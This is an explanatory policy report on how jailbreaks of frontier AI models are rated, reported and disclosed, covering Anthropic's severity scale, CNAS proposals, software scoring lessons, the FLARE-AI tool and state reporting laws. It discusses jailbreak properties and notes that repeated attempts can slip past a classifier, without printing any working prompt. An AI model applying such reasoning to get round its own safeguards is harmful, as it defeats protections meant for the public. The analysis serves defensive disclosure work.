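The total more than doubles between the first stage and the third, even though the model's capabilities stay the same. A rating can therefore go out of date quickly, so raters need to know what people are sharing and selling. Monitoring forums could help them keep track, even when it comes too late to give early warning.

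### The CNAS proposals

In a CNAS paper published on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, Ben Hayum suggests four axes that overlap a good deal with Anthropic's.

| CNAS axis | Closest CJS axis | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Breadth | CNAS also considers whether a jailbreak works in unrelated domains, while CJS covers only cyber |
| Depth | None | CNAS considers whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long task by an agent |
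| Unlocks | Capability gain | CNAS puts more weight on how much harm the answers could cause |
| Diffusion | Discoverability | CNAS gives a higher rating to a public prompt than to a public technique, a difference that CJS would treat partly as ease of weaponization |

Depth is the most useful addition because jailbreaks can badly reduce a model's performance on long tasks. A jailbreak that works well for single questions may therefore be much less useful for running an attack.

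Hayum wants the government to do the rating. CAISI and the NSA would run a standing process that receives reports, reproduces each jailbreak and its variants, tries it on other companies' models, rates it and decides what to make public. They would also meet model developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which can change quickly. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that long testing had found no universal jailbreak of its latest defences, but in April AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

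The response would then depend on the rating. From mildest to most extreme, the options are to patch the jailbreak, change the safeguards more broadly, check users' identities, and end public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. In June, the government went from Amazon's first call to the most extreme option in about a day. The administration would reply that it first asked for a fix and Anthropic refused. Testing the jailbreak on other models might have settled much of the argument, and it need not have taken long, because Anthropic had already done some of this testing by the evening of June 12.

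### Lessons from software severity scores

Anthropic borrowed the idea of a severity score from ordinary software, where the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has rated flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave vendors and security teams a shared way to describe severity, but many organisations also used it to decide what to repair first, and it works badly for that purpose. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, defenders can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work if they instead use forecasts from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). The newsletter also reports that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. The agency now uses a decision method that also factors in whether attackers are exploiting the flaw.

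People using the CJS scale could make the same mistake, since none of its axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Anthropic does mention active use as a factor in its response to the most severe cases. The scale also doesn't account for where the model is running. According to the newsletter, a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is a very different problem from a jailbroken agent with access to a company's production systems.

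Another weakness is that the companies drafting the scale also make the models it will rate. The newsletter would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral, but his objection is fair.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a revision of the scale since July. The main sign of progress since then is that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating system in November. The proposal brings in more developers, but the Forum is still an industry body.

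### Problems with reporting

A rating system helps only if reports reach someone who can use them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a legal risk in addition to restrictive secrecy terms and programmes that exclude jailbreaks. Testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's usage policy, and the protections that companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products, where users can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain the method that produced it.

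Developers may also not want reports because, as legal scholars have warned, a written record of a risk could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this may explain some of the silence. This is plausible, but the silence could also come from an overworked safety team, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accept anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations. One form has seven fields and another has 53. Developers told the researchers they need to know which version of a model was involved and how the user reached it, but most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

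Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately. In the launch post for FLARE-AI, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Some people post the jailbreak on social media instead.

### Proposed remedies

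Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, on every serious type of harm, and to publish their grading rules. The rules should be detailed enough for an expert to tell whether a jailbreak qualifies. An independent expert would hear appeals. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to publish how often it did so. A developer that regularly underrated jailbreaks would then damage its reputation.

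Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to share jailbreaks and fixes with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already have an agreement to do this. They ask the members to use it heavily and publish how much they use it, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether it works.

Their most ambitious proposal is an independent clearinghouse. It would screen the people who submit jailbreaks, grade the submissions, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to fix the problem, after which the finder could discuss the work publicly and collect a bounty from a common fund. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* had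 proposed a similar centre in March 2025.

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports of software security flaws, contacted the affected companies and arranged when to publish. FLARE-AI, a reporting tool launched on July 1, 2026, connects to it. A user first answers a few questions that determine which parts of the form appear. Six fields are compulsory. The tool then produces a standard machine-readable report and suggests developers, security bodies and incident databases that should receive it.

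When a report reaches CERT, its experts look for the same weakness in other companies' products and arrange disclosure if they think it necessary, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This would remove the need to report one jailbreak to many companies. But FLARE-AI launched as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and it can't make a developer respond.

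### The case for keeping reports private

CERT's approach suits flaws that a company can repair completely. Once a software company corrects the faulty code, the attack stops working for everyone who installs the update, and publishing the details does fairly little harm. The repair for a jailbreak, however, is often a classifier that recognises the technique most of the time. If a classifier blocked 99% of attempts, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The developer could notice so many attempts and ban the account, and Anthropic says that the little that still gets through wouldn't help an attacker. Even so, a jailbreak may never be completely safe to publish.

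The other affected models are a bigger difficulty. A clearinghouse could wait to publish until every developer had fixed its models, but developers can't fix open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If it waited for those too, it would never publish anything. A central collection of working jailbreaks would also be a target for thieves, and the risk of a leak grows with each company or agency that receives a report.

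These are good reasons to keep working prompts and harmful answers secret for a long time, but weaker reasons to hide that a jailbreak exists, which model it affects or how long the repair took, since none of this would help an attacker much. Private reporting also doesn't guarantee a calm response. Amazon took its finding to officials privately, and this led to a very public crisis, partly because nobody trusted by both sides was responsible for testing the finding.

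### What had changed by December 2026

The clearest changes are Anthropic's open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and OpenAI's decision to make its biology bounty permanent. Anthropic also promised that a team would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

There seems to be no independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks yet, and no public sign of the monthly meetings that CNAS proposed. An executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. Carnegie Mellon University expects that FLARE-AI and CERT could send reports to such a system. The government clearinghouse would cover only part of the problem, because a jailbreak that gets a model to give advice on biological weapons isn't a software vulnerability.

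State laws require some reports. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours. But California's definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, such as a catastrophe or an injury resulting from stolen model weights. A jailbreak that researchers find and nobody misuses wouldn't normally qualify, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report Amazon's finding. Officials who rely on this law will hear about most of the dangerous jailbreaks only after someone has used them to cause serious harm.
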